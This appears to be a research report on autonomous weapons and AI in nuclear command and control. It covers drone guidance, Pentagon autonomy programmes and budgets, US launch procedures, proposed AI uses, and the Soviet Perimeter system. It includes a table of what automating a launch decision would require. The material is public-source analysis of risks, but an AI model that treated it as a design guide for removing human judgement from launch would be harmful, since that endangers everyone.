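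The Fourth Law's five-step plan is a better guide to progress on the harder steps. When CSIS spoke to the company, terminal guidance was in serial production, automatic bomb release was in the laboratory, and automatic targeting was still in testing. A company can therefore sell terminal guidance, the first step, in large numbers before it finishes automatic targeting, the step that would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

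American development has usually been slower. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense from 2021 to 2025, and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman describe several attempts to speed it up. They report that nine of the first 23 projects in one joint experimentation programme proved mature enough to pass to the armed services. They also recall the Navy's planned uncrewed surveillance and strike aircraft, which became a refuelling tanker after more than a decade of development. Critics blamed resistance inside the Navy more than the technology.

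### Replicator's goal and its results

The Pentagon's Replicator program is the clearest example of a public target with a deadline. Hicks announced on 28 August 2023 that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. The systems would operate in several domains, such as air and sea, and were meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years and made its first deliveries in late spring 2024, about nine months after the announcement.

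The Replicator programme probably missed its deadline. A former defence official says in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) that the Department of Defense had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Soon after the deadline, DefenseScoop (2025) also reported a total below the goal, and officials declined to give it more details about the programme's status or cost.

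The delivery figure may come from one man, T.S. Allen, the programme's former director. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports him saying that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, gave the same totals at about the same time. Allen had left a few months before the deadline, when he thought the programme was on track, so his "hundreds" is not a final count. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether industry delivered enough drones by the end of August 2025, and that the Pentagon may have met the goal since.

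Accounts of the delay differ. Hicks and Sherman, who helped create Replicator and so are not neutral, stress that Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Wall Street Journal reporting, as summarised by Responsible Statecraft, attributes the delay more to the equipment. Some systems were unreliable, or too expensive and slow to build in quantity, and others were unfinished or existed only as concepts when officials selected them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones.

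The software problem matters more than the budget trouble for judging progress in autonomy. Factories can build more drones once money arrives, but without software to coordinate them, the armed forces need many operators, which defeats much of the purpose. The Pentagon made such software the focus of Replicator's second round and chose seven companies to supply it.

Even complete success would have been weak evidence of progress in target selection, because a force could field thousands of the systems the Pentagon confirmed without any of them choosing what to attack. Those systems include the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on a video screen, and small reconnaissance drones such as the Ghost-X.

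### The successors and their budgets

The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole Replicator portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under US Special Operations Command. By then a separate task force had taken over Replicator 2, the programme's counter-drone branch, which announced its first purchase in January 2026.

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is a 240-fold increase on paper. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that officials had said little about what the group had achieved.

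The real increase in work on autonomy would be much smaller. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request "consolidates and expands" oversight of all uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance. Some of the jump therefore probably comes from moving existing programmes under one heading. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives a total of $53.6 billion, which includes $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. "Collaborative autonomy", the heading closest to software that lets drones work together, gets $4.5 billion, or about 8 percent.

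Congress may not provide the money either. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. On 14 October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems as part of a $350 billion reconciliation package. The $50 billion probably overlaps heavily with the April request, although Military Times treats the two as separate. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), the House had backed only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled.

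Production targets have also changed. In November 2025 the Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, spoke of buying at least a million drones in two to three years. A month later the Army announced $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, with tens of thousands due in 2026. Hegseth told his October 2026 audience to expect "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year". That is well above the Army's plan for 2026, though he may have meant the fiscal year that had just begun, or all the services together.

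He also plans to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, with its own powers to buy and deploy such systems. The planned command and the large request show that American leaders want many more uncrewed weapons, but they are poor evidence of what those weapons will be able to do.

### The 18-month forecast

A Ukrainian developer known as Walrus told Euromaidan Press in an April 2026 article that he expected "increasing adoption within the next 18 months" of fully autonomous weapons, or by about October 2027. He is a mathematician who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, so he is well placed to know what engineers are testing.

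Walrus's forecast of increasing adoption seems hard to prove wrong, because even a rise from ten such drones to fifty would fulfill it. Walrus also gave no method or probability. The forecast would be more useful if it were about a specific event that outsiders could check, such as an order for 1,000 drones that receive a search area instead of a target, or a change in Ukraine's rule that a person must confirm the target.

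A fellow National Guard developer called Jack was more cautious, saying systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision remain "extremely difficult to make reliable at scale". The two men do not necessarily disagree, since an army under enough pressure might use more autonomous drones before they are reliable. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former top commander, expressed that pressure when he said the country must win the race for autonomy by 2027 at the latest, but he was not predicting that the technology will be ready by then.

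### Why progress is uneven

Software needs computing power, and a small drone can carry little of it. Most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, often with extra memory. A larger computer adds weight and drains the battery, leaving less capacity for explosives or range. If a model takes half a second to process each picture, a drone flying at 100 km/h will have moved 14 metres before it can respond to what the picture shows.

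The camera sets another limit. At one kilometre, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a strip two kilometres wide. If the image is 1,000 pixels across, a seven-metre tank takes up three or four of them, and Jack said that detection becomes unreliable when a target is only a few pixels in size. A narrower lens makes the tank larger in the image but covers less ground, and better sensors, especially thermal ones, cost far more.

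Fog, rain and darkness make images less clear. A model trained on summer images of a landscape can make mistakes when the same landscape is covered in snow. Both armies in Ukraine also put out inflatable tanks and fake guns to cause mistakes. Developers respond by retraining their models on new footage, but finding, sorting and labeling that footage is among the most expensive parts of the work.

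Telling friend from foe is harder than finding a vehicle. Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and have captured equipment from each other, so even a model that recognises a T-72 perfectly cannot identify which side is operating it. A pilot can use the unit's map, recent radio reports and the direction the tank came from, but a drone that has lost its link to the pilot has only its camera feed and the data its crew loaded before launch.

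These difficulties explain why some uses have advanced faster than others. An oil refinery stays in one place, so planners can load its picture weeks ahead. An interceptor's target is a drone against the sky, where there are few civilians to hit by mistake. Finding soldiers in a ruined village with software involves nearly all of the difficulties at once. By the end of 2024, Ukrainian companies had also done little to bring autonomous navigation to ground robots, according to CSIS.

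Testing adds further delay, because a change that helps the drone recognise one target may make it worse at recognising another. Approval can add more, since new American weapons may also have to pass the Pentagon's senior review. Hegseth wants to shorten such procedures, and at the October event he asked the panel to tell him "which rules can be signed away". Removing a review would get a weapon to soldiers sooner, but they might then discover faults in combat that a test would have found.

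### Why general AI progress does not carry over directly

General AI models have improved very quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests them, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

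A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful in programming, because a programmer can run the code, see that it fails and ask for another attempt, but an attack on the wrong truck can't be undone. The time horizon does not measure performance in smoke, under jamming or against an enemy trying to deceive the model. Because it is based on a 50 percent success rate, it is also a poor guide to failures that occur once in 1,000 attempts.

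Showing that a weapon rarely fails takes a lot of testing. Testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The trials also have to resemble real use. If the enemy adopts new camouflage or the maker changes the software, at least some of the testing has to be repeated.

A capable model is also only part of a weapon. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network is one piece among "35 other things that need to work well". If 35 parts each worked 99 percent of the time and failed independently, the drone would work only about 70 percent of the time. A better neural network would not fix faults in other parts, such as a bad pressure sensor. A jammed drone also cannot reach a large model in a distant data centre, so developers have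 to shrink the model to fit on board, which makes it somewhat less capable.

General AI can still speed up military work indirectly. Models that write software well could help engineers build control programs and simulations, and models that interpret images could help label footage. This would shorten the time to a prototype more than the time to a trustworthy weapon, which would still need field trials and approval.

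### Which trends have good support

The evidence is strongest that terminal guidance is spreading. Ukrainian makers, soldiers and officials describe it, a Ukrainian specialist reports the same change in Russian drones, and the government has bought it in quantity. The makers want sales, but Ukrainian soldiers have no obvious reason to exaggerate Russian progress. Terminal guidance probably also raises hit rates, especially for inexperienced pilots, but the figure of 70 to 80 percent needs a controlled test before anyone should plan around it.

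American budget documents clearly show that the Pentagon wants to buy far more uncrewed weapons. But Replicator's record is a reason to expect late deliveries, and Congress has not yet approved most of the new money.

The evidence that armies are moving towards routine use of drones that choose their own targets is mostly anecdotal, consisting largely of one unconfirmed test, company road maps and a forecast from a developer who does not give his real name. The evidence is strongest for progress in getting a weapon to a target that people have chosen. That progress makes an autonomous nuclear delivery vehicle more plausible, but it is little evidence that a machine could judge whether to launch.

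## How a nuclear strike is ordered, and where AI is entering

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. Machines already do much of the work before and after that order, and military officials want AI to do more of it. The American procedure is the best documented. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025) reconstructs it from declassified documents and interviews with former officials, including General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces.

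The procedure starts long before a crisis. The president sets broad objectives, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn them into more detailed guidance, and military planners match weapons to targets. Lawyers review the resulting strike options, which go into a "black book" that stays near the president. Planners keep revising the options. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, planners remove them from the target list.

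### From detection to the president's decision

Suppose Russia launches a large number of intercontinental missiles. American infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and software separates it from background such as sunlight reflecting off clouds. Ground stations pass the data to STRATCOM in Nebraska, to the Pentagon's command centre, and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado. Radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland would then detect the same missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch.

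American warning teams use a second set of sensors to catch errors. They rely on "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes as two independent sources that use different physical principles. A reflection that causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite will probably not cause one on a radar.

Computers estimate where the missiles came from and where they will land, but people judge whether the attack is real. Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM tell their commanders how confident they are. They also consider other intelligence and whether the United States is already in a crisis with the country concerned.

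Officials then discuss the warning in a series of secure conferences, with more senior people joining as the threat looks more serious. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander would explain the strike options, and other advisers would speak if the president asked them to and they were reachable.

The president doesn't need anyone's agreement to pick an option from the black book, ask for a new option, or wait for the missiles to land. Planners can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but one with hundreds of weapons and new objectives takes longer, partly because lawyers and several planning teams still have to review it.

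### From the order to the launch

A military aide follows the president with a briefcase known as the "football", which contains the strike options. Knight-Boyle also lists secure communications equipment among its contents, but the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* specifically says it doesn't contain any. The president proves their identity to the command centre by reading out a code from a card called the "biscuit", but the code can't launch anything.

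The Pentagon's command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. Staff can send it within a minute of hearing the order. They use several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines.

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. They check the launch order against codes from a locked safe, enter the number of the strike plan into their computers and turn their keys together. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. The missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarine crews need about 15 minutes according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation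 in Washington.

These checks establish that an order is genuine, but a missile crew can't tell from them how anyone reached the decision. If a machine could generate valid messages, crews would have no obvious way to distinguish them from a president's. Unlike missiles, bombers can turn back after launch.

A president could also order a strike when no attack is under way. The steps would be much the same, but without the time pressure. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and Kehler said he would have wanted to know why the president was calling about nuclear weapons at all. If the decision were automated, officers could not question the president in this way.

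If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, aircraft can take over and transmit launch orders. Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of AI and American NC3, writes that classified procedures then allow a senior officer on board to direct nuclear operations. It isn't publicly known whether this would ever amount to pre-delegation.

### Differences in Russia and China

Less is known about the procedures in other countries. In Russia the president also decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have their own briefcases, and outsiders disagree about whether the president needs their cooperation. Russia has had gaps in its satellite coverage and has depended more on ground radars, which detect missiles later. It also inherited Perimeter, the Soviet backup system for retaliating if the leadership is dead.

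In China, authority rests with the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China is thought to have kept most of its warheads separate from their missiles for decades. It planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it had little need to launch within minutes. This is changing as it builds silos and early-warning satellites, and the Pentagon believes it is preparing some of its missiles for launch on warning of an attack. The time pressure described below could therefore soon affect a third large nuclear power.

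### How much time a president has

Russian land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half as long, according to the Congressional Research Service. It cites analysts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the attack arrived. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives this time as "at best 2-3 minutes" in one account and 18 to 28 minutes in another.

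The largest of these figures doesn't contradict the others, because it covers the whole period in which officers detect the attack, assess it and inform the president. It is 30 minutes minus the time crews need to launch. The smaller figures cover only the time left for the president to think.

A rough calculation explains the gap between two minutes and ten. A 1975 RAND report, in a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. To get them clear of an attack that lands at minute 30, the president would have to decide by about minute 23. If radar confirms the attack at minute ten, about 13 minutes remain for assessment, the conference, the briefing and the decision. The president may get eight of those minutes or only two, depending mainly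 on how quickly everyone else works.

The same calculation gives a deadline of minute eight for a submarine-launched missile that lands after 15 minutes. The president might have to decide with little or no confirmation from radar.

These deadlines apply only to saving land-based missiles. Submarines at sea would probably survive the attack and could still retaliate. Defenders of the current policy stress that no president has to launch on warning, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, and they argue that having the option strengthens deterrence. Critics want to give up the option so that a president would have to wait for better information. A shortage of time is one of the main arguments for using AI, but governments could also gain time by changing their policies. In the defence act for fiscal 2019, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president longer to decide, which Chambers,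 Warden and colleagues carried out.

### Do hypersonic weapons cut this to single digits?

A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched by a rocket, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, turning along the way. Hays writes that warning could shrink to "only minutes" for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. This is true of some short-range attacks, but it can't be true of a glider flying from Russia or China to the continental United States.

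"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound, and ordinary intercontinental warheads already travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. To cover 10,000 km in nine minutes, a glider would have to average 18.5 km per second, which is faster than the roughly 11.2 km per second an object needs to escape the Earth's gravity. Even at the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 7.8 km per second, the trip would take 21 minutes, and air resistance slows a glider down.

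Even an ordinary ballistic missile can reach a target 1,000 km away in less than ten minutes. Warning time is short because the launch point is close, which has been a serious problem for Moscow, Seoul and the capitals of Europe since long before hypersonic gliders.

Gliders do make warning harder in other ways. Knight-Boyle points out that they can change course after leaving the rocket, so warning teams may not be able to predict what they will hit. They also fly far lower than ballistic warheads, so ground radar sees them much later. A radar can't see a glider at an altitude of 50 km until it is about 800 km away. Satellites would still detect the launch, but radar confirmation might come several minutes later. If it came at minute 18 instead of minute ten, the president and the warning teams would have five minutes instead of 13 before the deadline at minute 23.

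The claim about single-digit minutes is therefore wrong for a long-range glider's total flight time, but it could be right for the time left after radar confirms the attack. New satellites that can follow gliders throughout their flight should help, but they detect heat, as existing warning satellites do, so they wouldn't replace radar as a check that works on a different principle.

The orbital weapon with a glide vehicle that China tested in 2021 involves a similar trade-off, giving up speed for a better chance of avoiding radar. The weapon could approach the United States from the south, where Hays says radar coverage has been thinner since the military closed sites in Texas and Georgia. That route would take about an hour, roughly twice as long as the direct one.

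### Where AI is already in use

The United States already uses AI in nuclear warning, if the term includes programs that follow rules written by people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 specialists, describes such "classic AI" combining data from several command centres for early warning. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that rule-based software identifies missile launches and people validate them. These programs are relatively easy to test because the same input always produces the same output.

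Evidence of machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data, is weaker. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD program called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. But Pathfinder grew out of efforts to monitor airspace, so it isn't good evidence that machine learning is used to assess ballistic-missile attacks. They also say AI already does support jobs such as predictive maintenance, which involves looking for signs that equipment is about to fail.

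Shanahan seems to contradict this, writing in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. He may have meant newer kinds of AI, or functions closer to the launch decision. Even so, his statement is hard to reconcile with what General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 about opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). Hays describes the situation more precisely, saying that STRATCOM is exploring AI but the United States has not explicitly decided to use it at NC3's critical decision points.

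### What the military is testing and what it wants

The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that picks out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing software that would autonomously defend important networks against cyberattack. The Pentagon is also building AI-assisted networks that link sensors to conventional weapons. Hays considers these networks relevant to nuclear forces, but says the Air Force's version is not formally part of nuclear operations.

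Officers have publicly described more ambitious plans. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command proposed on a panel that AI choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the president to the forces. He argued that a human operator could not tell which of many possible routes an enemy had compromised. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to plan maintenance and upgrades before equipment fails.

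Cotton wanted AI to help with planning so that, if a president asked for something new, he could come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours, he said in November 2024. He also wanted AI to process intelligence and track the status of his forces. A month earlier, he had said that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools, but he did not say that any were in service. He insisted that AI must never make the decision itself.

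Some proposals would bring AI closer to giving advice. Hays discusses software that would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an enemy's reactions and point out options that leaders had missed. He presents this as a possible use of AI, and there is no public confirmation that American nuclear commanders use such software.

Old equipment is holding these plans back. By some estimates, American NC3 consists of up to 250 separate systems, and the workshop participants thought much of it was too outdated to run modern AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising it from 2025 to 2034. Designers can therefore still decide where to use AI, but the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for making that choice.

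### Would AI give leaders more time and better information?

Hays, a supporter, writes that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would leave time for a longer conference with more people. For example, if software cut the time needed to assess an attack from five minutes to two, the president could spend the other three asking questions.

The time saved won't necessarily give the president longer to decide, though. Some workshop participants warned that quick analysis could encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. In Cotton's planning example, AI might draft a new strike option in two minutes, but lawyers and planners would still have to review it. If they work at their usual pace, the process saves less time than the two-minute draft suggests, and if they hurry, they are more likely to miss a mistake.

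Combining sensor data is probably the most useful application of AI close to the launch decision, but it could weaken the check that dual phenomenology provides. Suppose a satellite and a radar each produce a false alarm once in 1,000 trials, for unrelated reasons. Both would give a false alarm in the same trial only once in a million. If one program interprets the data from both, and a fault in it creates a matching false alarm once in 10,000 trials, simultaneous false alarms become about 100 times more likely. Officers would see that the two sensors agreed and might not realise that the software caused the agreement. Designers could reduce this risk by keeping the two sets of data separate until a person has seen both.

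Critics also doubt that people would catch such errors. Neuman wants a human in the loop to make sure the transmitted data is right, but he also said that corrupted data would leave no way of knowing whether the output was sound. A person is a weak safeguard without an independent source to check against, and automation bias weakens that safeguard further, especially when an officer has only four minutes left.

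Mistakes could also start in the intelligence tools outside the nuclear system, which worry Shanahan. For example, a language model might summarise intercepted messages for an analyst and present a conditional threat as a firm one. The analyst's report goes into a larger assessment, which another program uses to rate the likelihood of an attack. By the time the president hears the conclusion, nobody in the conference may know that a language model was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and help leaders know what to ask about, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model was wrong.

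Hays rates message routing a medium risk. It seems safer because the software doesn't interpret anything, but a program that keeps rerouting traffic could accidentally cut an important official out of the conversation. He rates maintenance and training low risk. His high-risk group includes automated threat assessment by models that nobody can properly inspect, and crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative because they are short of time.

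That ranking is sensible, mainly because engineers can test some of these applications better than others. If a program predicts that an antenna will fail within a month, they can check whether it does. They can also test missile-warning software against thousands of recorded launches, although not against a real nuclear attack. Nobody has comparable data on how leaders behave once a nuclear war has begun, so a program that predicts an enemy's reaction could sound convincing for years without anyone finding out whether it works. The case for AI is therefore weakest for crisis advice, the application that would influence the president most directly.

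### What an autonomous launch decision would require

None of the American proposals would give a machine the authority to launch, but they would automate more of the steps around the decision. A government that later wanted a machine to make that decision would then have less left to build. It would mainly have to let the machine choose a strike and give it a way to issue valid orders. Human crews could stay in place, as long as they obeyed those orders.

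| Step | Automated now | AI proposed or under test | Change needed for an autonomous launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Software supports planners, who write and review the options | Drafting new options in minutes | None, if the machine chooses from existing plans |
| Detection | Satellites and radars find launches | Better separation of missiles from clutter | None |
| Assessment | Software combines data and estimates flight paths; officers judge whether the attack is real | Combining more sensors and flagging anomalies | The machine's judgement would count without an officer's confirmation |
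| Conference | Secure networks connect officials | Modelling escalation and an enemy's reactions | The machine could act without consulting anyone |
| Decision | Nothing; the president decides | Decision support, with the president still choosing | A government would give the machine authority to choose a strike |
| Authentication | Machines generate codes; people use them to confirm the president's identity | Detecting false or altered messages | The machine would have valid codes of its own |
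| Transmission | Networks carry the message by several routes | Choosing the fastest and safest route | The machine could create and send launch messages |
| Crew action | Computers load the targets; officers check codes and turn keys | Monitoring weapons and verifying unlocking codes | Crews would obey the machine's orders, or remote launch would replace them |
| Flight | Missiles guide themselves | None needed | None |

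## Nuclear systems that came closest to autonomy

The Soviet Union came the closest of any known state to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, went on combat duty in 1985. It could send launch orders to the surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leadership or cut it off. Specialists agree on most of the system's design but disagree about whether a person still had to start the launch.

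The United States had the same fear and relied more on officers who were given launch authority in advance. Two newer Russian weapons, the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile, travel to their targets automatically after people have ordered an attack.

### Why Soviet planners wanted a backup

A country with thousands of warheads can't retaliate if nobody is left to give the order or the order doesn't arrive. Soviet planners began to study this problem seriously in the late 1960s, according to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). A government commission recommended preparing to absorb an American attack and then strike back with whatever survived. This plan could work only if the order reached the surviving missiles. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would be left, but that these could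 still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Launch on warning was a poor alternative because the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States and so detected incoming missiles late. Podvig thinks the warning satellites it added later gave leaders little extra time. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, was more confident. In Hines and Mishulovich's *Interview with Colonel General Korobushin* (1992), he said that radar could confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and that an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. That might be enough time to respond to missiles from the American mainland, but not to one that reached Moscow in less than ten minutes.

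Soviet leaders began to fear such a "decapitation" strike in the late 1970s, as David Hoffman, the journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009). NATO was preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, a few minutes' flight from the western Soviet Union. Washington said their range fell short of Moscow, but Soviet officials did not believe it. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) dates the invention of Perimeter to the 1970s, and the first Pershing IIs did not arrive until late 1983, so the missiles made an existing project more urgent.

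Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter, and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a Russian weapons designer, said that the Soviets also built the system to restrain their own leaders, according to a magazine passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who doubts that the country can retaliate later has a reason to launch at the first alarm. Switching on Perimeter lets that leader wait to see whether the missiles are real.

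Yarynich helped build the system, so he had reason to defend it. Its secrecy gives his account some support, since a doomsday machine can reassure its owners but can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. But the support is modest, because the Soviet military kept almost everything about its nuclear forces secret.

### From activation to launch

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, political and military leaders would confer over a secure network and could send a "preliminary command" from terminals in their briefcases. This command connected the launch circuits and authorised a reserve command post to act under certain conditions. It did not launch anything, so leaders could send it on evidence too weak to justify a strike.

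*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, lists three conditions for a launch without a direct order from the top:

- The supreme commander had authorised it in advance.
- The equipment confirmed that there was no contact with the supreme commander.
- Sensors recorded nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a magazine article based partly on interviews with Yarynich, describes the checks as a chain of if-then steps. Once an official had switched Perimeter on, it monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. If they indicated a nuclear explosion, it checked for a working link to the General Staff, according to an extract in Isegoria (2009). If the link was not working, launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, according to another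 extract in the student blog post *The Doomsday Machine* (2009).

In Hoffman's book, the duty officers sat in a concrete sphere deep underground. Their only decision was whether to launch the command rockets once they had advance permission, had lost contact with Moscow and had evidence of explosions. They could not choose targets or change the war plan. Yarynich told Hoffman that a young officer in that position might see no point in destroying what was left of the world. It is unclear whether the officers' orders left them free to refuse, and Podvig writes that the extent of their autonomy is unknown.

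The command rockets carried radio transmitters over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without action by their crews. Blair and the 2001 chapter agree on this part of the system, so the officers in the bunker may have been the last people with any choice about launching.

The Soviets rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent an activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message included part of the unlocking codes. The station then ordered the launch of a command rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, from the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence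 saw two missiles take off 40 minutes apart, which looked like an ordinary test.

### Was Perimeter ever fully automatic?

Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, thought the system was almost fully automated. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists considered his theory unlikely but by no means impossible.

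The 1984 rehearsal can't settle whether a sensor or an officer triggers the launch, because the rocket would look the same to foreign radar and satellites in either case.

The Soviet participants contradict one another. Korobushin told the American researcher John Hines in December 1992 that a system was "in place" to launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

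Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger. His director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the system existed. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records Surikov as saying that the trigger "was never realized".

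Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, describe the same disagreement among the officials Hines's team interviewed. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser on military doctrine, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the military had deployed the trigger for use in crises.

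Surikov's account is more convincing than Korobushin's. An engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own work, and Surikov named the people who approved and rejected it. Korobushin was answering a question about an American directive that the Soviets associated with attacks on their leadership, so he had a reason to stress that such attacks would be futile. He may also have described the machinery correctly but left out the officers in the bunker. Both interviews survive only as summaries based on notes, which could easily have omitted that detail.

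The dates may explain some of the confusion. Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, so he could have been considering the automatic trigger around the time of the November rehearsal. People who worked on Perimeter at the time might have sincerely remembered an automatic system that never entered service.

Written evidence also favours Surikov. Soviet documents that Podvig cites record a 1980s proposal to switch on an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary about it. The proposal lacked enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated in that mode. The 2001 chapter describes an earlier plan in which the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. The Soviets dropped it because they might not have been able to stop the process.

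Counting the books on each side would be misleading because many of them share sources. The 2001 chapter relies mainly on a later book by Blair, although it reaches a different conclusion about the trigger. It also uses the writings of Yarynich, who was an important source for Hoffman and Thompson. The documents and the interviews with Surikov and Danilevich are more independent of these accounts, and they suggest that a person still had to approve the launch. A tribute to Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012) calls the system "partially automatic", which is probably the best short description. However, engineers may have built a circuit for automatic operation that the military never used.

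### Why the system needed no modern AI

In Blair's version, Perimeter was conditional automatic retaliation. In the more likely version, it came close to that, but officers still had to decide whether to launch, so it was pre-delegation with a lot of automatic equipment. Perimeter did not make an autonomous launch decision in either version, because it did not judge an enemy's intentions.

Soviet engineers could automate the checks with 1970s electronics because each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pressure reading was above a set level or whether a radio link worked. A few relays and a timer can combine the answers into a launch signal, though machine learning might be better at telling an explosion from an earthquake.

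Using several kinds of sensor removes some false alarms, as it does in American missile warning. An earthquake, for example, shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation. It is harder to guard against an event that meets every condition but is not the war that planners had in mind.

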